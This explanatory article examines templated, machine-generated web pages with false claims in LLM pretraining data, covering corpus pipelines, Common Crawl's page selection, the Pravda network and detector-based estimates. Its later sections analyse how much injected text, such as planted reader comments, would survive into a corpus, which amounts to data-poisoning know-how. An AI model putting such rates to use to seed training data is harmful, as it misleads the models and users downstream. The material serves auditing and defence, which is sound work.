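# Templated machine-generated web pages with false claims in language-model training data

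## What these pages are and how a model meets them

Large language models get much of their knowledge from web pages, some of which are generated from templates. Many publishers write one text with gaps and use software to fill in names, dates, places or prices, producing thousands of pages. Many of these pages are accurate and useful, but others state invented facts in the assured tone of an encyclopedia entry. When those pages end up in a pretraining corpus, the large text collection on which a language model first learns, the model trains on them the same way it trains on an actual encyclopedia.

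The brackets in this invented template mark what a script fills in: "[Name] was born on [date] and has a net worth of [amount]." Here a script has filled it in for three fictional people, with the inserted items in italics.

| Page text | What is false |
|---|---|
| *Edda Marlowe* was born on *3 May 1974* and has a net worth of *$4 million*. | The amount |
| *Tobias Renn* was born on *19 October 1958* and has a net worth of *$2 million*. | Nothing |
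| *Priya Calloway* was born on *1 January 1970* and has a net worth of *$4 million*. | The date and the amount |

The words "was born on" and "and has a net worth of" are fixed. The bracketed positions are slots, where the inserted text changes from page to page. Suppose the script copied Marlowe's birthday from a reliable database and picked her net worth at random. Renn is a politician who has to publish his finances, so both of his details are right. The database had no birthday for Calloway, so the script used 1 January 1970, the date from which many computer systems count time. Nothing in the wording shows any of this, so only someone with outside knowledge could tell that Renn's page is the true one.

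Real pages can be cruder. *Why Are There Rumors About Why Are There Rumors About* is a live web page with an incompletely filled template. Its heading still shows the code "{Celebrity |Famous |}%title%{ Net Worth| Wealth| Profile}", where the bars separate alternative words for the script to choose among and "%title%" is evidently the slot for a name. The script used a search phrase in place of a person's name, and the page estimates the phrase's fortune at $57 million to $98 million, citing "extensive analysis of public records and media sources". Two pages on different sites, *Risks To Fact Checkers Fact Checking At Internet Scale* and *Scam Alert Fake Celebrity Persona Scam Alert Fake Celebrity Persona*, share a sentence that begins "We've compiled comprehensive wealth data, income records, and financial insights for". Both invite the reader to "uncover" a net worth breakdown. *Top 5 Fact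 Checking Websites To Fight Misinformation* uses "discover" instead, and estimates the net worth of the phrase in its title at $33 million to $40 million.

The same thing happens to living people. In *im so rich*, the writer Matthew Dicks describes looking up his own net worth and finding "many, many websites" that agreed it was between $1.5 million and $5.5 million, which he calls inaccurate. In another version of the post, he mentions that one site's entry on his love life was dated December 2021, long after he began dating his future wife in 2004.

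A figure with no demonstrated basis may still be correct, though. For *Simone Biles’ ‘Net Worth’ Appears in Deceptive Ad* (2021), staff at the fact-checking site Snopes clicked through 226 pages of a celebrity slideshow. They noted that a $6 million figure for the gymnast Simone Biles had also appeared on several well-known websites but was not official, and that the slideshow gave no source for its $12 million figure for the comedian Bill Burr.

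### Templated, machine-generated, false

Calloway's page is templated, machine-generated and false, but these properties don't always occur together. A page is templated if someone made it by inserting varying items into a fixed text, whether a script or a language model did the inserting. It is machine-generated if software produced its main text, with or without a template. It is false if it contains a statement that does not match the real world. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, applies a strict version of this last standard and counts a claim as false if it holds only within a belief system, such as astrology.

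Company terms and conditions come from a template alone. A lawyer writes every sentence, software adds the company's name, and the result is normally accurate. Purely templated text dominates some duplicate counts. *K2-V2* (2025), which documents an openly published language model, reports that large clusters of near-duplicates (documents that share most but not all of their word sequences) usually hold disclaimers or terms and conditions. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that the most frequent duplicates in RedPajama, an open training corpus, are templated citation details.

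A railway's timetable pages are also templated, and software produces nearly everything on them, yet they are as accurate as the database behind them. Deleting templated pages to remove falsehoods will delete these too.

Machine-generated text can also be free of both templates and errors, as when a language model writes a correct explanation of long division from scratch. Developers also add machine-generated text to training data on purpose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. A late stage of their training uses 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and more than half of that text comes from sources the team labels synthetic, mostly mathematics, code and questions with answers.

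People also write false pages by hand, without software or a template. For example, someone might post on a forum that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. When Lin and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 about breaking a mirror, the largest version repeated this superstition, an example of what they call an imitative falsehood.

Most of the evidence on templated pages concerns their repeated wording, not the accuracy of their claims. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched for near-duplicates in four text collections, including C4, Google's filtered version of the public web archive Common Crawl. Much of what they found in C4 was computer-generated and identical "except for the names of places, businesses, products, dates, and so on". One page sells flights from Halifax to Basel, "roughly 6 a week", and a near-duplicate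 sells flights from Maui to Dubrovnik, roughly 7 a week. The largest cluster held 250,933 documents. Near-duplicates were far rarer in English Wikipedia, and most of those the team saw were automatically generated pages, such as the outcomes of sports games, which are presumably right. Lee and colleagues were studying repetition and did not check whether any flight, price or score was correct.

Their examples also show that the fixed text around the slots can be false. One template in C4 describes a hospital as "committed to providing outstanding patient care" before offering a price comparison for some procedure. The same praise appears for every hospital in the publisher's list, good or bad, though no one checked whether it was true of any of them.

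*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a large English corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan. It reports clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of templated pages that share one skeleton but contain different values, such as tax calculations by jurisdiction, salary calculators by state and colour-code sheets. The paper calls the pages in such a cluster semantically equivalent, which is reasonable for removing redundancy. But the tax rates of two states are separate facts, and either can be wrong while the other is right. A measured share of machine-written pages is also not an estimate of the share of false ones.

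### Two meanings of "boilerplate"

Researchers who build corpora use "boilerplate" in two ways. Usually they mean the text around a page's main content. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla study of Common Crawl, uses it for things like the names of navigation menu items. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) records an extreme example, a drop-down menu of month names that recurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl. Researchers also use the word to mean an entire formulaic page, like the three at the start. Below, "boilerplate" has this second meaning.

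The distinction matters because the standard tools target boilerplate. Text extraction takes the main text out of a page's HTML and drops the rest. In the system that *AICC* (2025) describes, a small language model labels each block of a page as main content or boilerplate. The sentence about Edda Marlowe's fortune is main content, so a perfect extractor keeps it. *ReScraper* (2026) states that its extraction model does not judge whether the main content is worth training on, so a second model has to decide that.

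Extraction may remove an accurate timetable because it is laid out as a table, yet keep a fluent sentence that states an invented fortune. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three widely used extraction programs. One of them, jusText, sorts blocks of text by features such as length, density of links and frequency of common function words, and it generally removed tables. Among models trained partly on pages rich in tables, the one that used jusText's output scored 1.6 on a test of questions about tables, while the one that used output from another program, resiliparse, scored 11.9.

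### What training rewards

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to turn any sequence of tokens into a probability for every possible next token. The Olmo 3 models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. The splits between tokens need not follow the parts of a word. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows the name DEEPSEEK split into D, EEP, SEE and K.

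During pretraining, the first and longest stage, software shows the model text from the corpus and adjusts the parameters so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. The quantity that it tries to make small is the loss, which Kalai and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of text in the corpus, $x$ is a document from it, and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to that document. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. Suppose a page continues "Edda Marlowe was born on 3 May 1974 and has a net worth of $" with the token "4", and the model gives that token a probability of 0.01. The token adds $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to the loss. If training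 raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only about 0.7. The reduction is the same whatever Marlowe's actual net worth is, because the loss depends only on the text in the corpus and the probabilities the model gives it.

When pages disagree about a fact, the number of pages making each claim affects what a model learns. For example, ten pages might have the same words up to the amount, with nine giving $4 million and one giving the correct $1 million. If a model gives probability $q$ to the false amount and $1-q$ to the true one, its average loss at that point is $-0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.9$. The model that best predicts these pages would therefore produce the false amount nine times in ten. Real pages vary in wording and real models generalise across them, so the probabilities will match the counts less closely, but the influence of the counts is why it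 matters that so many sites agree about Dicks.

After a modest number of copies of a template, a model predicts the fixed words almost with certainty. Those words then add very little to the loss, and what is left to learn is in the slots. Birthdays are a standard example of what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, because no pattern connects a name with a date and a model can learn the date only from documents that contain it. A made-up net worth is arbitrary in the same way, and for an obscure person the templated page may be the only document that gives one.

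Krestnikov (2026) writes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that the training objective "carries no prior toward truth". Truth can still gain an advantage indirectly if true statements are easier to predict than false ones. In his experiments with small models, the largest of the four sizes in the main comparison modestly favoured correct answers over scattered errors. With one exception, correct answers had no such advantage over errors that followed a single consistent rule. The corpus also has no labels marking its errors. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists a shortage of negative examples among the reasons models confuse fact with fiction.

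A wrong answer does not necessarily come from a bad page. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a model fitted to an error-free corpus would still produce errors, because it has to spread probability over plausible statements that it cannot tell apart. Errors in the corpus cause further errors. Finding a false net worth in a model's output therefore does not show where the figure came from.

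Pretraining produces a system that continues text, and later stages, loosely called fine-tuning, turn it into one that answers questions. In one common method, Baack explains, workers write example answers and rank several outputs for the same request, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on pretraining and the stages close to it for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and about 9 days on everything afterwards. This later training can make a model more truthful, since people may prefer correct answers, and Kalai and colleagues note that it does reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The people ranking the outputs are likely to recognise those falsehoods, but it seems much less likely that any of them would know Edda Marlowe's net worth.

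### From the web to the corpus

Before any of this, a page has to survive the construction of the corpus. The usual steps are these:

1. Crawl: a program fetches pages from the web and stores them; most open corpora start from Common Crawl's stock.
2. Text extraction: software keeps the main text of each page and drops menus, footers and similar matter.
3. Language selection: a classifier keeps the pages in the languages that the builders want.
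4. Rules: fixed thresholds throw out pages that are, for instance, too short or too full of symbols.
5. Quality classifier: a trained model scores each text, and the builders discard low scorers or use them less.
6. Duplicate removal: software finds identical and nearly identical documents and keeps one of each group.

Pipelines differ in which steps they use and in what order. All five pipelines compared in *CORTEX* (2026) remove duplicates, but C4's has no step for extracting the body of a page. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents and had 38.8 billion left after applying rules and selecting by language, then 9.7 billion after removing duplicates. They ran the quality classifier last.

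Cuts on that scale surely remove some of the false pages, if only because those pages are repetitive or badly written. But no step in the list compares a statement with a record of the facts. For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues trained a model to score every document on nine qualities, which include coherence, completeness, logic, knowledge and educational value but not factual accuracy.

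## How a page gets from its publisher into a training set

Once a publisher has a template and a list of names, each extra page costs almost nothing, so even a page that hardly anyone reads can be worth publishing. Most publishers make these pages for advertising, sales commissions or search ranking, and some for political influence.

### Why publishers make these pages

Programmatic advertising software buys space on web pages automatically, without anyone at the advertiser checking the page first. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reports that many "AI content farms", which publish machine-generated articles in bulk, exist to earn money from these ads. MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers* reports that in 2023 NewsGuard found 393 programmatic ads from 141 major brands on 55 unreliable AI-generated news sites. According to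 the agency Winsome Marketing, an invented story involving Coca-Cola and the Super Bowl ran beside ads for Expedia, AT&T and GoDaddy. NewsGuard and the detection company Pangram Labs have since flagged more than 3,000 content farms, and The Decoder reports that 300 to 500 new ones appear each month. These figures cover machine-generated sites in general, some of which probably don't use templates.

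Other publishers earn affiliate commissions on sales that begin with a link on their page. Templates suit this business because every product or flight route can have its own page. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* quotes Common Crawl's director on domain parks, networks of interlinked "junk pages trying to sell you blenders and stuff". The director did not say how the parks earned money, but commissions or ads seem likely.

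Search ranking matters to all of these publishers because search engines send them readers. In *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025) searched Bing for 2,000 article titles from the how-to site WikiHow and ran a detector over the sites that came up. The sites it classified as mostly written by language models often looked like generic blogs with many ads and made-up authors. They did not rank significantly lower than the rest, so Bing was apparently not penalising them.

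Some pages exist only to raise the ranking of others. Search engines treat links to a site as a sign that it matters, so spammers build large networks of pages that link to one another. Nagel (2023), Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, reports in the slides *Common Crawl* that in October 2017 the crawler collected 56 million pages from 70,000 domains in one such network, or 1.5% of the crawl. Those pages linked to 320,000 domains and 2.5 billion subdomains in all.

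Marketers now have a reason to try to get their pages into training data. Common Crawl's *From SEO to AIO* (2025) told businesses that being in training data was becoming as valuable as a high search ranking once was. Common Crawl's *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (2026), which presents a free guide for the same audience, states that "training-data inclusion behaves like a ranking factor". This advice is for ordinary businesses, but people who want to spread false claims have the same incentive. Software already writes some of the text meant for language models. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 llms.txt files, which describe websites for language models, and found that a plugin had produced two thirds of them.

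Baack notes that website owners who don't want AI companies to use their work increasingly block or misdirect crawlers. They can misdirect a crawler by giving it generated text instead of the real page, and that text may be false or merely useless.

The Pravda network, a political case, is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab in April 2026, concludes that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of language models. This is an inference about motive, though a plausible one. Pravda doesn't fill in templates, but its articles reach a training corpus by the same route as templated pages.

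### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl's archive for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. The web has far more, so Common Crawl has to choose which pages to include. Nagel notes that a single site's sitemap, the list of pages it publishes for crawlers, can contain 2.5 billion addresses. Common Crawl keeps a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023, and adds to it from sitemaps and from links on pages it has already crawled.

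Following every link would bring in a great deal of spam. Since 2017 Common Crawl has instead ranked domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily someone could reach a domain by following links from elsewhere. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula, which in terms of incoming links is

$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(u,v)}.$$

Here $v$ is the domain being scored, $u$ is any other domain, and $d(u,v)$ is the number of links in the shortest path from $u$ to $v$. A domain that links directly to $v$ adds 1 to its score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to $v$ adds nothing.

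Common Crawl's way of scoring domains makes small link farms nearly useless. The web graph it built from its crawls of June to August 2026 has about 120 million domains. Suppose that half of them can reach a well-known site in three links. Those domains give the site a score of 60 million ÷ 3, or 20 million. A spammer who points 10,000 new domains at one site adds only 10,000 to its score. PageRank, Google's original measure, bases a domain's score on the scores of the domains that link to it. Common Crawl considers PageRank easier to inflate with artificial links.

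The ranking then determines which pages the crawler fetches. When Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, asked on the archive's mailing list how this works, Nagel replied with the steps:

1. Software takes each page's score, adds a little for every day since the last fetch, and adds more if the crawler has never fetched the page. It subtracts points if, for example, the page was missing last time.
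2. It skips every page whose total is below a threshold.
3. It sorts the remaining pages of each domain by score and selects from the top until the domain reaches its limit. It skips the rest.

Nagel gives the limits for 2022. A top domain could have up to 35 million addresses, with no more than 150,000 on any one host (a full site name, such as a single blog on a blogging service). A domain ranked below 64 million, or one the crawler had never seen, could have up to 1,000. The limits for domains in between followed a logarithmic scale.

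Common Crawl also limits the size of the whole crawl, partly to keep spam down. Its director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach into lower-ranked pages and "you're going to get more junk". Spam is the only kind of content that Common Crawl's staff manually intervene to stop, because a crawler can get stuck in a domain park. The director described such a crawl as 80% pages from one park. But the staff don't aim for a crawl free of spam, and Nagel accepts in his slides that some will be in the data because it is part of the web. A false page on a well-linked domain is as likely to be crawled as a true one.

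### A site with a million generated pages

Suppose a publisher puts a million generated pages on a new domain that hardly anyone links to. Under the 2022 limits, one crawl would include at most 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. Corpus builders usually combine many crawls, and twelve with no repeats would collect up to 12,000 pages, or 1.2%. The actual number would probably be lower, since about half of the addresses in a typical crawl also appeared in an earlier one.

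A high rank would help a lot, but a site on a single host still could not get all million pages into one crawl. Each crawl is limited to 150,000 addresses per host. The crawler also waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, so a crawl of about 14 days has time for at most roughly 242,000 requests to that host.

Very large sites are rare. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive contains pages from 33.1 million domains, an average of about 65 pages per domain (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Common Crawl counted only eight domains with more than a million pages in its December 2025 crawl. The largest was the blogging service Blogspot, with 19.4 million pages on 243,824 hosts. The flight-search site Kayak had 183,811 pages, and software presumably filled in most of them from a database.

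However, an auditor who searches only for domains with suspiciously many pages can miss a large publisher, because the limits apply to each domain and one publisher can own many domains. The spam network of 2017 averaged just 800 pages per domain. Common Crawl has since limited how many subdomains it crawls per domain, and it tries to block the worst networks.

A single crawl also doesn't reliably show how much of a site the archive contains. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that never change. Many templated pages never change, so the latest crawl may lack pages that an older one contains. An auditor needs to search every crawl that went into the corpus.

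### What the Pravda count shows

DFRLab found that all of Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It thinks the crawler had probably begun to treat the domain as more valuable, which would fit how Common Crawl sets its limits.

This is a thousandfold increase, but even if all 40,000 Pravda articles had been in the November 2025 crawl, they would have made up less than 0.002% of its 2.29 billion pages. DFRLab nevertheless expects them to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That could happen on a narrow subject that few other pages discuss, but the count is not evidence that it will.

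A page in the archive is not necessarily in anyone's training data. A developer may not use that crawl, or may filter the page out. To look for signs of actual training, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. This was no use for Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer. DFRLab therefore tried older material:

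| Material | In Common Crawl | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable Russian News, a site in the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| An article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Pages archived without their text | Not reproduced |
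| A paid press release for a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary | Archived with its text | Reproduced almost word for word |

The Glassbridge articles were missing because those sites load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run. Common Crawl's archive therefore has the articles' addresses but only empty pages, so an auditor who counted addresses would have included these articles even though their text was missing.

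The RT result is good evidence that Meta trained on that article, but the text could have come from another website or another crawl. The failure to reproduce Reliable Russian News is weaker evidence that it was absent from the training data, since a model can reproduce only a small part of the text it was trained on. DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised". Its tests support this for a few texts from before 2024, but don't show whether any model was trained on Pravda.

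### Multiplying the stages

A better estimate has to follow text through every stage. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did this for reader comments, the text that visitors add below an article. They wanted to know how often text that an outsider had added to a page would reach a finished corpus, and wrote the probability as a product:

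$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page accepts text}) \times P(\text{extracted}) \times P(\text{passes filters}).$$

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. Graf and colleagues took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments in stored copies with short test passages, then ran the copies through the extraction program and filters behind Dolma 3, the corpus used for Olmo 3. They posted nothing on real websites. The last column of this table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

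| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has reader comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the test passage | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes fixed rules, such as length and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The full product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% of crawled pages. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which is higher than the product of its own factors.

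Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus, while 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus. The pages with test passages would make up more than 0.13% of the finished corpus. However, the estimate assumes that someone has added text to every page with comments, which is far from true. Graf and colleagues also warn that some websites have defences against automated comments that don't appear in a stored copy of the page, and that another developer's filters could give a different result.

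None of these rates comes from a wholly templated site, where each factor would be different. The first would be 100%, because the publisher controls every page. But Graf and colleagues began with pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so the calculation for a templated site must also include the share of the site that the crawler collects. For the unknown domain with a million pages, that share is at most 0.1% per crawl.

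Extraction would probably keep more than 71.9% of the false sentences on templated pages, because they are usually main content, while comments are a borderline case. It would keep a smaller share of facts in tables, and none of the text that the crawler never received, as with Glassbridge.

The effect of the filters is harder to predict. They evaluate each page as a whole, and in this experiment most of each page was an ordinary article that someone else had written. On a templated site, the result would depend on the template. A fluent template could pass more often than the average page with comments, while a short or repetitive one could cause every page to be rejected.

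Fewer than half of Common Crawl's pages are in English, which probably explains most of the loss at the language filter. Nearly all the pages of a site written in English would pass that filter. If the other two filters worked as they did for comments, they would let through 0.288 × 0.471, or about 14%, instead of 5.5%. The unknown domain would then get about 140 of its 1,000 crawled pages into the corpus, and a top-ranked site with 150,000 crawled pages would get in about 20,000. These figures are rough because the rates come from a different kind of page, but they suggest that a site's rank could matter more than the filters.

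They also leave out duplicate removal, which made no difference to the comments because each test passage was on a different page. If the software treated all the pages from one template as near-duplicates, it would leave the unknown domain and the top-ranked site with one page each.

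## Estimating how many such pages a corpus holds

Following one site through the pipeline gives a number for that site only. A whole corpus has billions of documents, far too many to read, so an auditor has to estimate from a sample. The work has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of documents from the corpus.
2. Classify each one, usually with software, as templated or not, or as machine-written or not.
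3. Correct the resulting share for the classifier's errors.
4. Check the claims in a smaller random subsample against outside sources.

Many published estimates stop at the second step, and very few reach the fourth. Most also count only text written by language models, which leaves out many other machine-generated pages. The flight pages that Lee and colleagues found in C4, for example, came from a 2019 crawl, years before ChatGPT, and a detector trained to recognise a language model's style would not necessarily flag them.

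### Pew's count

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a freely available detector that scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted any page scoring at least 0.2 as showing signs of AI authorship. In July 2026, 10% of the sampled pages met that threshold.

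Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. The first figure is lower because a crawl contains many old pages. But Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and that these pages are not a random sample. Blogs and news sites usually date their pages, while product listings and timetables often don't, so the 35% may not represent templated pages well.

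Pew also ran 62,370 of the pages through a commercial detector from the same company, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. They would often agree by chance, because both class most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. If the two flagged about equally many pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5% and did not flag roughly a third of the pages that the other did. The estimate of the overall share is more reliable than the classification of any single page.

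### Correcting for the detector's errors

A detector flags some human-written pages and misses some AI-written ones. Let $p$ be the true share of AI-written pages, $t$ the true-positive rate (the share of AI-written pages that the detector flags) and $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of human-written pages that it flags). The observed share $q$ is then

$$q = p\,t + (1-p)\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{t-f}.$$

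In the first half of 2026, Pew's detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages. In the first half of 2021 it flagged 1.09%. Language models had written almost none of those earlier pages, so 1.09% is a reasonable value for $f$. Pew did not publish a true-positive rate. Assuming 95% gives

$$p = \frac{9.35 - 1.09}{95 - 1.09} = \frac{8.26}{93.91} \approx 8.8\%.$$

However, 95% is probably too high. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested the same detector on RAID, a collection of texts from many language models, and it caught 72%. Their cut-off differed from Pew's, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but using 72% in the formula raises the .com estimate to 11.6%.

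Sampling error matters much less, because with 41,116 .com pages the margin is about 0.3 percentage points either way. An auditor would do better to spend money on labeling a few thousand pages from their own corpus, to measure the detector's error rates, than on a larger sample.

The table applies the formula to each type of domain, using that type's 2021 rate as $f$. The last column gives Visokay and colleagues' estimates for August 2026, which cover all languages.

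| Domain | Flagged, early 2021 | Flagged, early 2026 | Corrected, if $t$ = 95% | Corrected, if $t$ = 72% | Visokay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.09% | 9.35% | 8.8% | 11.6% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.83% | 4.59% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.57% | 1.03% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.41% | 0.76% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5.8% |

For the .gov row, the detector flagged only about five of Pew's 669 pages in 2026 and about two of 445 in 2021, so a couple of flagged pages more or less would change the corrected figure a lot.

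### Why two studies with the same detector disagree

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls and ran Open Pangram on all of them and a second detector on those containing English. They fitted a statistical model that lets the detectors' error rates vary with factors such as language, text length and domain type. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. For English-only pages, the estimate is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure.

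Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Visokay and colleagues included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which is 58% of what Common Crawl captured, while Pew's methodology mentions no minimum. If none of the shorter pages contained AI text, the 32.8% estimate would fall to about 19% of all English pages. The detection cut-offs also differed. The detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 at Visokay and colleagues' cut-off and about 1% at Pew's, so their cut-off probably caught more AI text as well. Their model also adds back pages that the detectors missed, which Pew did not try to do.

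These differences could account for the whole gap, but only if Pew's detector missed a lot of AI text. By the formula, a true share of 19% would produce Pew's 10% if the detector's true-positive rate were about 48%. That would be poor by the standards of RAID, but benchmark results don't always hold on real pages. The second detector, Binoculars, caught 73% of AI text in RAID. On the web pages, Visokay and colleagues' model estimated its $t - f$ at between −0.06 and 0.04, meaning that it flagged AI pages about as often as human ones. The correction is useless for such a detector because it divides by $t - f$, which is close to zero. It seems safest to say that between a tenth and a third of English pages in a recent crawl contain AI-written text.

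Templates can also make the correction inaccurate, because it assumes that $f$ has stayed the same since 2021. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives cluster within domains, "consistent with the detector's being triggered by site templates". If a shop's human-written product text triggers the detector, and the shop has added a million pages since 2021, all of those pages are false positives that the 2021 rate doesn't include.

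Using the wrong $f$ can greatly distort the estimate. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages containing English and another language. An auditor who used the 4.5% rate for English-only pages as $f$, and 72% as $t$, would conclude that AI had written 36% of those pages, when it had written almost none. It is therefore worth measuring $f$ separately for templated pages, using old pages from the same kinds of template.

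### The share of what?

Estimates also differ because researchers count different things. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages that the Internet Archive, a non-profit web library, first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They estimate that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The marketing firm Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, puts the share at 50%, but only for articles. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite sampled 55,400 English web addresses from Common Crawl, limited to dated articles and listicles of at least 100 words. The study by He and colleagues instead counted whole sites that language models had mostly written.

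| Source | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in the July 2026 crawl | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with 500 characters of text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, one page from each, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles, early 2026 | 50% |
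| He and colleagues | Sites in a random sample of the web | 4.3% |
| He and colleagues | Sites in Bing's results for how-to searches | 10% |

Whether to count pages or sites matters especially for templated pages. Dolezal and colleagues took at most one page per host, so a site with a million templated pages counted no more than a personal homepage. That makes sense for studying how people publish, but a model trains on every page that survives filtering, so an auditor needs the share of documents or, better, of tokens. The share of tokens is probably higher than the share of pages, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages with 300 words or more contain AI text, compared with 15% of pages with fewer than 150.

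None of these figures describes a finished training corpus either. If AI-written pages pass the filters at rate $s_a$ and other pages at rate $s_h$, their share of the corpus becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,s_a}{p\,s_a + (1-p)\,s_h}.$$

Pew's 10% share would rise to 18% if AI-written pages were twice as likely as other pages to be kept, and fall to about 5% if they were half as likely. An auditor who samples the finished corpus doesn't have to guess the rates at which pages are kept, and can calculate them by also sampling the crawl.

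### Counting without a detector

Before ChatGPT, the machine-generated text that researchers counted was mostly machine translation, and they found ways to count it without a detector. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, used records of where documents came from. It reports that the website contributing the most text to C4 was a patent archive that uses software to translate foreign patents into English. More than 10% of the archive's patents in C4 came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English. This is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, because some applicants also file their own English version.

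The method works only where someone knows how a site makes its pages, but within that site it is much more reliable than judging pages by their style. An auditor could apply it to known publishers of templated pages, and the resulting count would be a minimum for the whole corpus.

For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues took sentences that earlier researchers had matched with their translations in Common Crawl data from 2017 to 2020, and grouped all the versions of each sentence across languages. This gave them 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, of which 57.1% belonged to groups covering three or more languages. Sentences in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic measure of translation quality than those in only two, which suggests that software had translated them.

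The 57.1% is a share of the sentences that have a translation, not of the whole web. Only 9.4% of the English sentences in the underlying crawls had a translation, and some of those were originals rather than translations. The proportion is much higher in languages with little text online.

Thompson and colleagues also searched for the sources of 100 opinion and conversation sentences that appeared in many languages. Most came from low-effort English articles, such as one with six tips for new boat owners, which publishers had probably translated in bulk for advertising revenue. The sentences weren't necessarily false, and measuring translation quality can't establish whether they were, because a false sentence can be translated perfectly.

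### How many of the pages are false

Dolezal and colleagues then checked claims from the pages. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and paid annotators looked for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. The researchers then compared each month's share of refuted claims with its share of AI text and found no significant correlation (−0.19, p = 0.27). In their survey, 75% of US adults expected AI text to make false information more common.

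This is weak evidence that AI text does no harm to accuracy, because the samples were so small. Fifty annotators had five articles each, or 250 in total, which is fewer than eight for each of the 33 months. Some of those were repeats for measuring agreement between annotators, and each month's articles yielded at most 40 claims.

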